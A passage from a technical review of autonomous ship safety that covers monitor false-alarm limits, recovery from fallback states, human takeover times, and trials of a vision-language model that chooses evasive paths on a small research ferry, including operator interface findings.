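| Stop in a busy fairway | 15 percentage points | 1 in 100 | 1 per 35 hours |

With these numbers, a monitor that raises one false alarm per hour could safely slow or steer the ship, but should not stop it. The scene monitor that Christensen and colleagues tested would raise 72 to 144 false alarms per hour, far above every limit in the table. One solution is to use several thresholds. A moderate anomaly score could slow the ship and start a check with another sensor, while a stop would require a high score and confirmation.

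The calculation counts only accidents, so the practical limits are probably stricter. A ferry with six-minute crossings and a monitor that raises one false alarm per hour would stop unnecessarily about ten times in 100 crossings. Øie and colleagues also warn that operators can overlook an important alarm among many others. Operators who get used to overriding stops may also override a stop for a real container.

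### Returning to normal operation

Under the Code, designers should also define in advance how a ship recovers from a fallback state. A low anomaly score does not prove that the danger has passed. A wave may have hidden the container for a few seconds, or the container may be so close that the bow hides it. For a camera 20 metres above the water and 60 metres behind an 8-metre-high bow, the bow hides the first 40 metres of water ahead of the ship, so the score could drop just before the ship hits the container.

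After an alarm about an object, the ship should keep estimating the object's position even when it is out of view. The ship could resume its route and speed once the object is safely astern, or once an operator has confirmed that the alarm was false. If the object disappears from the images before then, the ship should stay clear of the object's estimated position and continue slowly until other evidence shows that the water is empty.

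After an alarm caused by the weather, the ship should return to normal only when conditions are clearly better than the limit. Suppose it slows down when visibility drops below 2 kilometres. If it sped up again at 2.1 kilometres, patchy fog could make it change speed every few minutes, which would confuse other ships. It would be safer to wait until visibility has stayed above 2.5 kilometres for ten minutes. Likewise, after an alarm caused by an unfamiliar scene, the score should stay well below the alarm threshold for some time before the ship returns to normal.

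The ship must also distinguish a low score from a missing one, because the lack of an alarm is not evidence of clear water if the camera or monitor has stopped working. After repeated unexplained alarms, the ship should not return to normal operation automatically. If there are three in an hour, for example, it could stay at reduced speed until someone has checked the camera and the recorded images.

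Operators will want to stop recurring alarms, such as one caused by a crane in the home port. The simplest solution is to add images of the crane to the monitor's stored normal scenes, but the monitor could then ignore a new object that resembles the crane. Under the Code, the owner should re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations (the document that describes the ship and how it works) after any software change. Engineers should therefore test such a change on shore, using both the crane and real unknown objects, before the ship relies on it.

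## What happens before a human takes over?

When a monitor reports the floating container to a remote operations centre (ROC), an operator has to look at the images, understand the danger and take the controls. Even by the shortest estimates, this takes too long when the container is 300 metres ahead, so the ship has to start a manoeuvre before the operator takes over. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could choose the manoeuvre.

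### How long does the gap last?

*Takeover time* (Shyshova, Gadhavi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experimental results for highly automated inland vessels. According to Christensen and colleagues, the results suggest that a human is likely to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios.

A human can need minutes to take control of a merchant ship. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A captain called this way resembles a remote operator, because the ship has been running without them and they don't yet know what is wrong. On average, the captains said they needed 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine cases. For emergencies, nine of the 47 said five minutes,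 and the longest estimate was ten. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

These figures come from memory and a small sample. They also include the walk to the bridge, so they are probably too high for an operator who already sits beside the controls. But a captain on the bridge can feel the ship move and hear its engines. Lynch, in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that remote operators lack such physical cues and depend more on technology.

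Urgency made little difference to how quickly the captains responded. They had an average of 8.1 minutes to act in their most stressful call and 10.3 minutes in their most recent one, but took just over three minutes to respond in both. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to every call and judge its urgency only when they arrive. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that car drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations. The average takeover time across its studies was 2.7 seconds, but this is a poor guide for ships because a driver is already at the wheel with the road in view.

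An operator's workload also matters. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 gamers and navigators in a simulator. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, or lacked decision-support software. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Participants monitored passively for 5 or 30 minutes beforehand, which affected their boredom but had only minor effects on performance. A real watch lasts for hours, so the study is weak evidence about performance at the end of a night shift.

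Each participant first responded to an event that the automation had detected, then had to notice another without its help. An operator faces the second task when the monitor misses the container.

### How far does the ship travel?

At 12 knots, a ship covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and 1.1 kilometres in three minutes. To leave enough time for an operator, the monitor must first detect the obstacle at a distance of at least

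d = v · (t_confirm + t_takeover) + d_manoeuvre

where v is the ship's speed, t_confirm the time needed to confirm the alarm, t_takeover the time the operator needs, and d_manoeuvre the distance needed to turn or stop.

Suppose confirmation takes 4 seconds, or two more images at one image every 2 seconds, and the ship needs 200 metres to turn clear. The ship in the earlier example stopped from 10 knots in 400 metres, so with the same deceleration it would need about 580 metres to stop from 12 knots.

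| Time to take over | Detection distance needed to turn | Detection distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 350 m | 720 m |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 970 m |
| 3 minutes | 1,340 m | 1,710 m |
| 5 minutes | 2,080 m | 2,450 m |

A container detected at 300 metres is too close in every row. Detecting it much earlier would be difficult, because at 1,340 metres the camera on the Finnish sightseeing boat would show it about 7 pixels wide and less than 2 pixels high.

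Slowing down in advance would give the operator more time, but not always enough. Turning takes 200 of the 300 metres, which leaves 100 metres for confirming the alarm and taking over. If the turning distance stayed the same, the ship could go no faster than about 8 knots if the operator needed 20 seconds to take over, or about 1 knot if the operator needed three minutes. Braking only after the alarm is confirmed, with 275 metres left, would delay the collision by only about 7 seconds.

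The captains' time budgets of eight to ten minutes therefore don't apply to the container. Collision avoidance was the most common reason for the captains' most stressful calls, and a bridge officer can often see another ship 3 kilometres away. At 12 knots, covering that distance takes 8.1 minutes. The officer would have much less warning of a low steel container.

### A model that chooses a path

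Knowing where an object is may be enough to steer around a container, but not to respond safely to a diver's flag. Christensen and colleagues built a manoeuvre selector for such cases on their 5-metre research ferry. After an alarm, it works as follows:

1. The water-segmentation network eWaSR separates water from everything else in one camera image.
2. The software generates short, straight paths ahead of the bow and projects them onto the image.
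3. It removes any path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of something that is not water.
4. It keeps up to 15 paths with widely spaced end points and numbers them on the image. The number 0 stands for holding position.
5. A vision-language model receives this image with written instructions, which tell it to prefer 0 if it is uncertain. It describes what it sees, why it matters and what to do, each in at most 15 words, and chooses a number.
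6. The vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot or holds position until the operator takes over or the alarm clears. It does not choose again, and its overall route stays unchanged.

The vessel also holds position and notifies the operator if the model returns no answer or an invalid one, or if there are no paths to choose from. This design fits the fallback rules described earlier because designers can approve the type of manoeuvre in advance.

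Restricting the model to numbered paths prevents it from steering the vessel onto a quay, provided the water mask is right. If eWaSR labelled the container as water, one of the paths could lead straight through it, and the model would have to detect the container itself. The 40-pixel margin also covers less real distance as objects get closer. With the Finnish camera, it would be 2.7 metres for an object 100 metres away and 27 centimetres for one 10 metres away. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding sensors that measure distance, such as radar or lidar.

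The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The software combines the two commands:

F = (1 − α) · F_auto + (0.5 + 0.5α) · F_operator

F_auto is the force command from the automation, and F_operator is the force command from the operator. While the operator uses the joystick, α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. The operator's command has half its full effect immediately, and the operator has complete control by the end of the transition.

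The operator can therefore influence the vessel at once, but may have to wait to overrule the automation. If both requested equal forces in opposite directions, the automation would prevail until α reached one third. This delay probably matters little at 1 knot, where the automation needs little thrust and the operator can request more. On a faster vessel, it could be dangerous, and an emergency control that immediately sets α to 1 would be safer.

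### Does the model understand the scene?

The selector's main test used the 40 harbour scenes described earlier, ten for each of four hazards. The understanding score runs up to 1, with half the weight on recognising the hazard, a quarter on explaining its importance and a quarter on proposing a sensible response. Christensen and colleagues tested ten models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, making 21 versions in total. The table shows the five versions with the best trade-off between score and speed. Its last column shows how often people judged the chosen path acceptable.

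| Model and reasoning effort | Understanding score | Delay | Distance covered at 12 knots | Acceptable choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 6 s | 35 m | 45% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.83 | 7 s | 44 m | 60% |
| GPT-5, low | 0.85 | 17 s | 106 m | 68% |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.87 | 30 s | 185 m | 58% |
| GPT-5, high | 0.87 | 59 s | 366 m | 55% |

More reasoning barely improved the average score, and 6 seconds was enough for most of the benefit. Diver flags were a serious weakness. GPT-5 at high effort scored only 0.62 on them, compared with 0.96 on fires, 0.98 on signs and 0.91 on people in the water. GPT-4.1 scored 0.53 on the flags.

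A language model, GPT-5, graded the answers. It had no information about which company's model had written each answer, but it may still have given higher grades to answers phrased like its own. People rated the chosen paths, so those ratings avoid this problem.

### Does it choose better than a simple rule?

For each scene, at least 11 people marked every path they found acceptable, as well as the best one. A choice counted as acceptable if at least 60% approved it. Christensen and colleagues ran each model three times per scene and used the majority choice. They compared the models with simple rules, including always holding position and always taking the path furthest to starboard.

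| Choice | Fire (of 10) | Diver flag (of 10) | Person in water (of 10) | Sign (of 10) | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 68% |
| Hold position | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 45% |
| Keep to starboard | 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 50% |

The best argument for using a model is that each simple rule fails badly on at least one type of hazard. Holding position was acceptable in only one flag scene, and keeping to starboard was acceptable in only one sign scene. GPT-5 did at least moderately well on all four hazards. It also picked one of the paths people liked best in 48% of scenes, compared with 38% for holding position and 13% for keeping to starboard.

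However, the evidence that the model is better overall is weak. The 95% confidence interval for its 68% runs from 52% to 80%, which overlaps the intervals for holding position (31% to 60%) and keeping to starboard (35% to 65%). The model's lead over keeping to starboard is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21 points if the choices are treated as independent samples. A scene-by-scene comparison could be more precise, since all the methods were tested on the same images.

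The 68% is probably also too high, because it is the best of 21 results on the same 40 scenes. GPT-5 did worse with more reasoning, at 58% and 55%, which suggests that chance played a part. Its result at low effort also fell to 59% when reworded instructions encouraged it to choose a path unless all the paths looked unsafe.

In the 20 scenes with flags or people in the water, keeping to starboard was acceptable 14 times, more often than any model's choices were. GPT-5 at low effort made 11 acceptable choices. Keeping to starboard in those scenes and holding position in the others would have given 27 acceptable choices out of 40, the same as GPT-5. This combined rule was chosen with hindsight, and a vessel could apply it only if something first identified the hazard. But it suggests that a model may be more useful for recognising a hazard than for choosing the path.

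GPT-4.1 had one of the better understanding scores, but for every type of hazard it made the same number of acceptable choices as it would have by always holding position. It probably did choose to hold position almost every time, even when its description called for something else. A designer could instead write a response for each known hazard and have the model identify the hazard. That would not help with hazards nobody had thought of, where a general model should have its greatest advantage.

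Captains may overlook hazards too. In the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, captains mentioned fire only when describing their most stressful call to the bridge, and never among the usual reasons for being called. Whoever prepares a list of responses should therefore ask captains about unusual events as well as routine ones.

### Fires and trials on the water

For the ten fire scenes, Christensen and colleagues calculated how far each choice would move the vessel away from the fire at 1 knot. They used GPT-5 at low effort, the version that made acceptable choices most often.

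| Choice | Average change after 10 s | After 30 s | After 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | −0.3 m | +1.1 m | +3.5 m |
| Hold position | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Keep to starboard | −2.6 m | −2.9 m | −2.9 m |
| Keep course | −4.0 m | −4.3 m | −4.3 m |

The model did better than the simple rules after a minute, but most of its average gain came from one scene, in which the distance grew by 19.5 metres. The average gain in the other nine was only about 1.7 metres. In at least one scene, the vessel ended up slightly closer to the fire. All the paths led forwards, so the model could not choose to back away, which might have been the best response to a fire ahead. The calculation started only once the model had chosen a path, so it left out the delay of about 17 seconds.

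The sea trials were five runs past a diver's flag in a sheltered harbour. Christensen and colleagues raised the alarm by hand, and GPT-5 at medium effort chose a path after about 30 seconds. In the run they describe in detail, it recognised the flag and chose a path down the middle of the channel, clear of the buoy. In every run, an operator in the ROC then took over and brought the vessel safely to a dock.

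The trials show that the alarm display, the selector and the override can work together on a real vessel. They do not show that the selector can act before an operator takes over, because it took longer than the 20 seconds an operator might need. The trials also did not measure how quickly a person could take over after the alarm, because participants came to the controls only after the model had decided and the vessel had started its manoeuvre.

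The delay was harmless at this vessel's speed. At 1 knot, the ferry covers about 15 metres in 30 seconds, and the method assumes that it starts from rest. A ship at 12 knots would cover 185 metres in that time and, unlike the ferry, could not hold position or set off along any of 15 straight paths. If a container were 300 metres ahead and the ship needed 200 metres to turn, only the two fastest versions in the table would produce an answer early enough, even with no time allowed for confirmation. Christensen and colleagues recommend starting with a model that responds in under 10 seconds, repeating its assessment, and calling a slower model if time allows. For an object straight ahead, ordinary collision avoidance should begin the turn without waiting for either model.

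All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A new test should include real fires and signs, as well as moving traffic, rain and darkness. It should also run the model on board instead of in the cloud.

### What did the operators find unclear?

A ship can avoid an accident before a human takes over and still have one during the handover. Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed 100 studies on autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

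The five people who took over the research ferry were recruited internally. None had steered a vessel remotely before, and three had no boating experience. They described their thoughts aloud during the run and answered questions afterwards. All five understood the hazard to some extent and considered the system more useful than no guidance. They struggled most with knowing who was in control. Several could not tell whether the automation was steering or only suggesting a path, what it was trying to do, or when it had begun to avoid the flag.

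The joystick system may have added to this confusion, although Christensen and colleagues did not test that. During a transition, the operator and the automation both steer. If the operator lets go of the joystick for long enough, the automation gradually takes back control. This protects the vessel if the connection fails, but an operator who pauses to read a message could lose control without realising it.

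Participants also struggled to divide their attention between two screens. The upper one showed the camera view with the alarm and the model's explanation, and the lower one a map. Those who watched the camera often missed the map's record of where and when the system had detected the hazard, while those who watched the map paid less attention to what was happening on the water. The system did not track the flag continuously, which made it harder to judge whether the vessel would stay clear.

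The explanations had three parts of up to 15 words each, which was too long to read while steering. At 240 words a minute, 45 words take about 11 seconds to read, more than half of a 20-second takeover. "Diver flag, 40 metres, starboard" would be quicker to understand, and the rest could appear on request.

Christensen and colleagues recommend always showing whether the vessel is under automatic, manual or shared control, and announcing every change. They also suggest marking the hazard, its distance and the vessel's intended path in the camera view, and keeping the map for wider context. These changes are sensible, but they are based on five people in one scenario, and nobody has yet tested whether they shorten a takeover.

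The captains' answers also suggest that machines are worse than people at handing over control. In their most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the junior officer's handover fully effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages. An officer can answer questions and explain what they have already tried. On an unmanned ship, the display has to show what the monitor detected, what the ship has done since and how much time is left.
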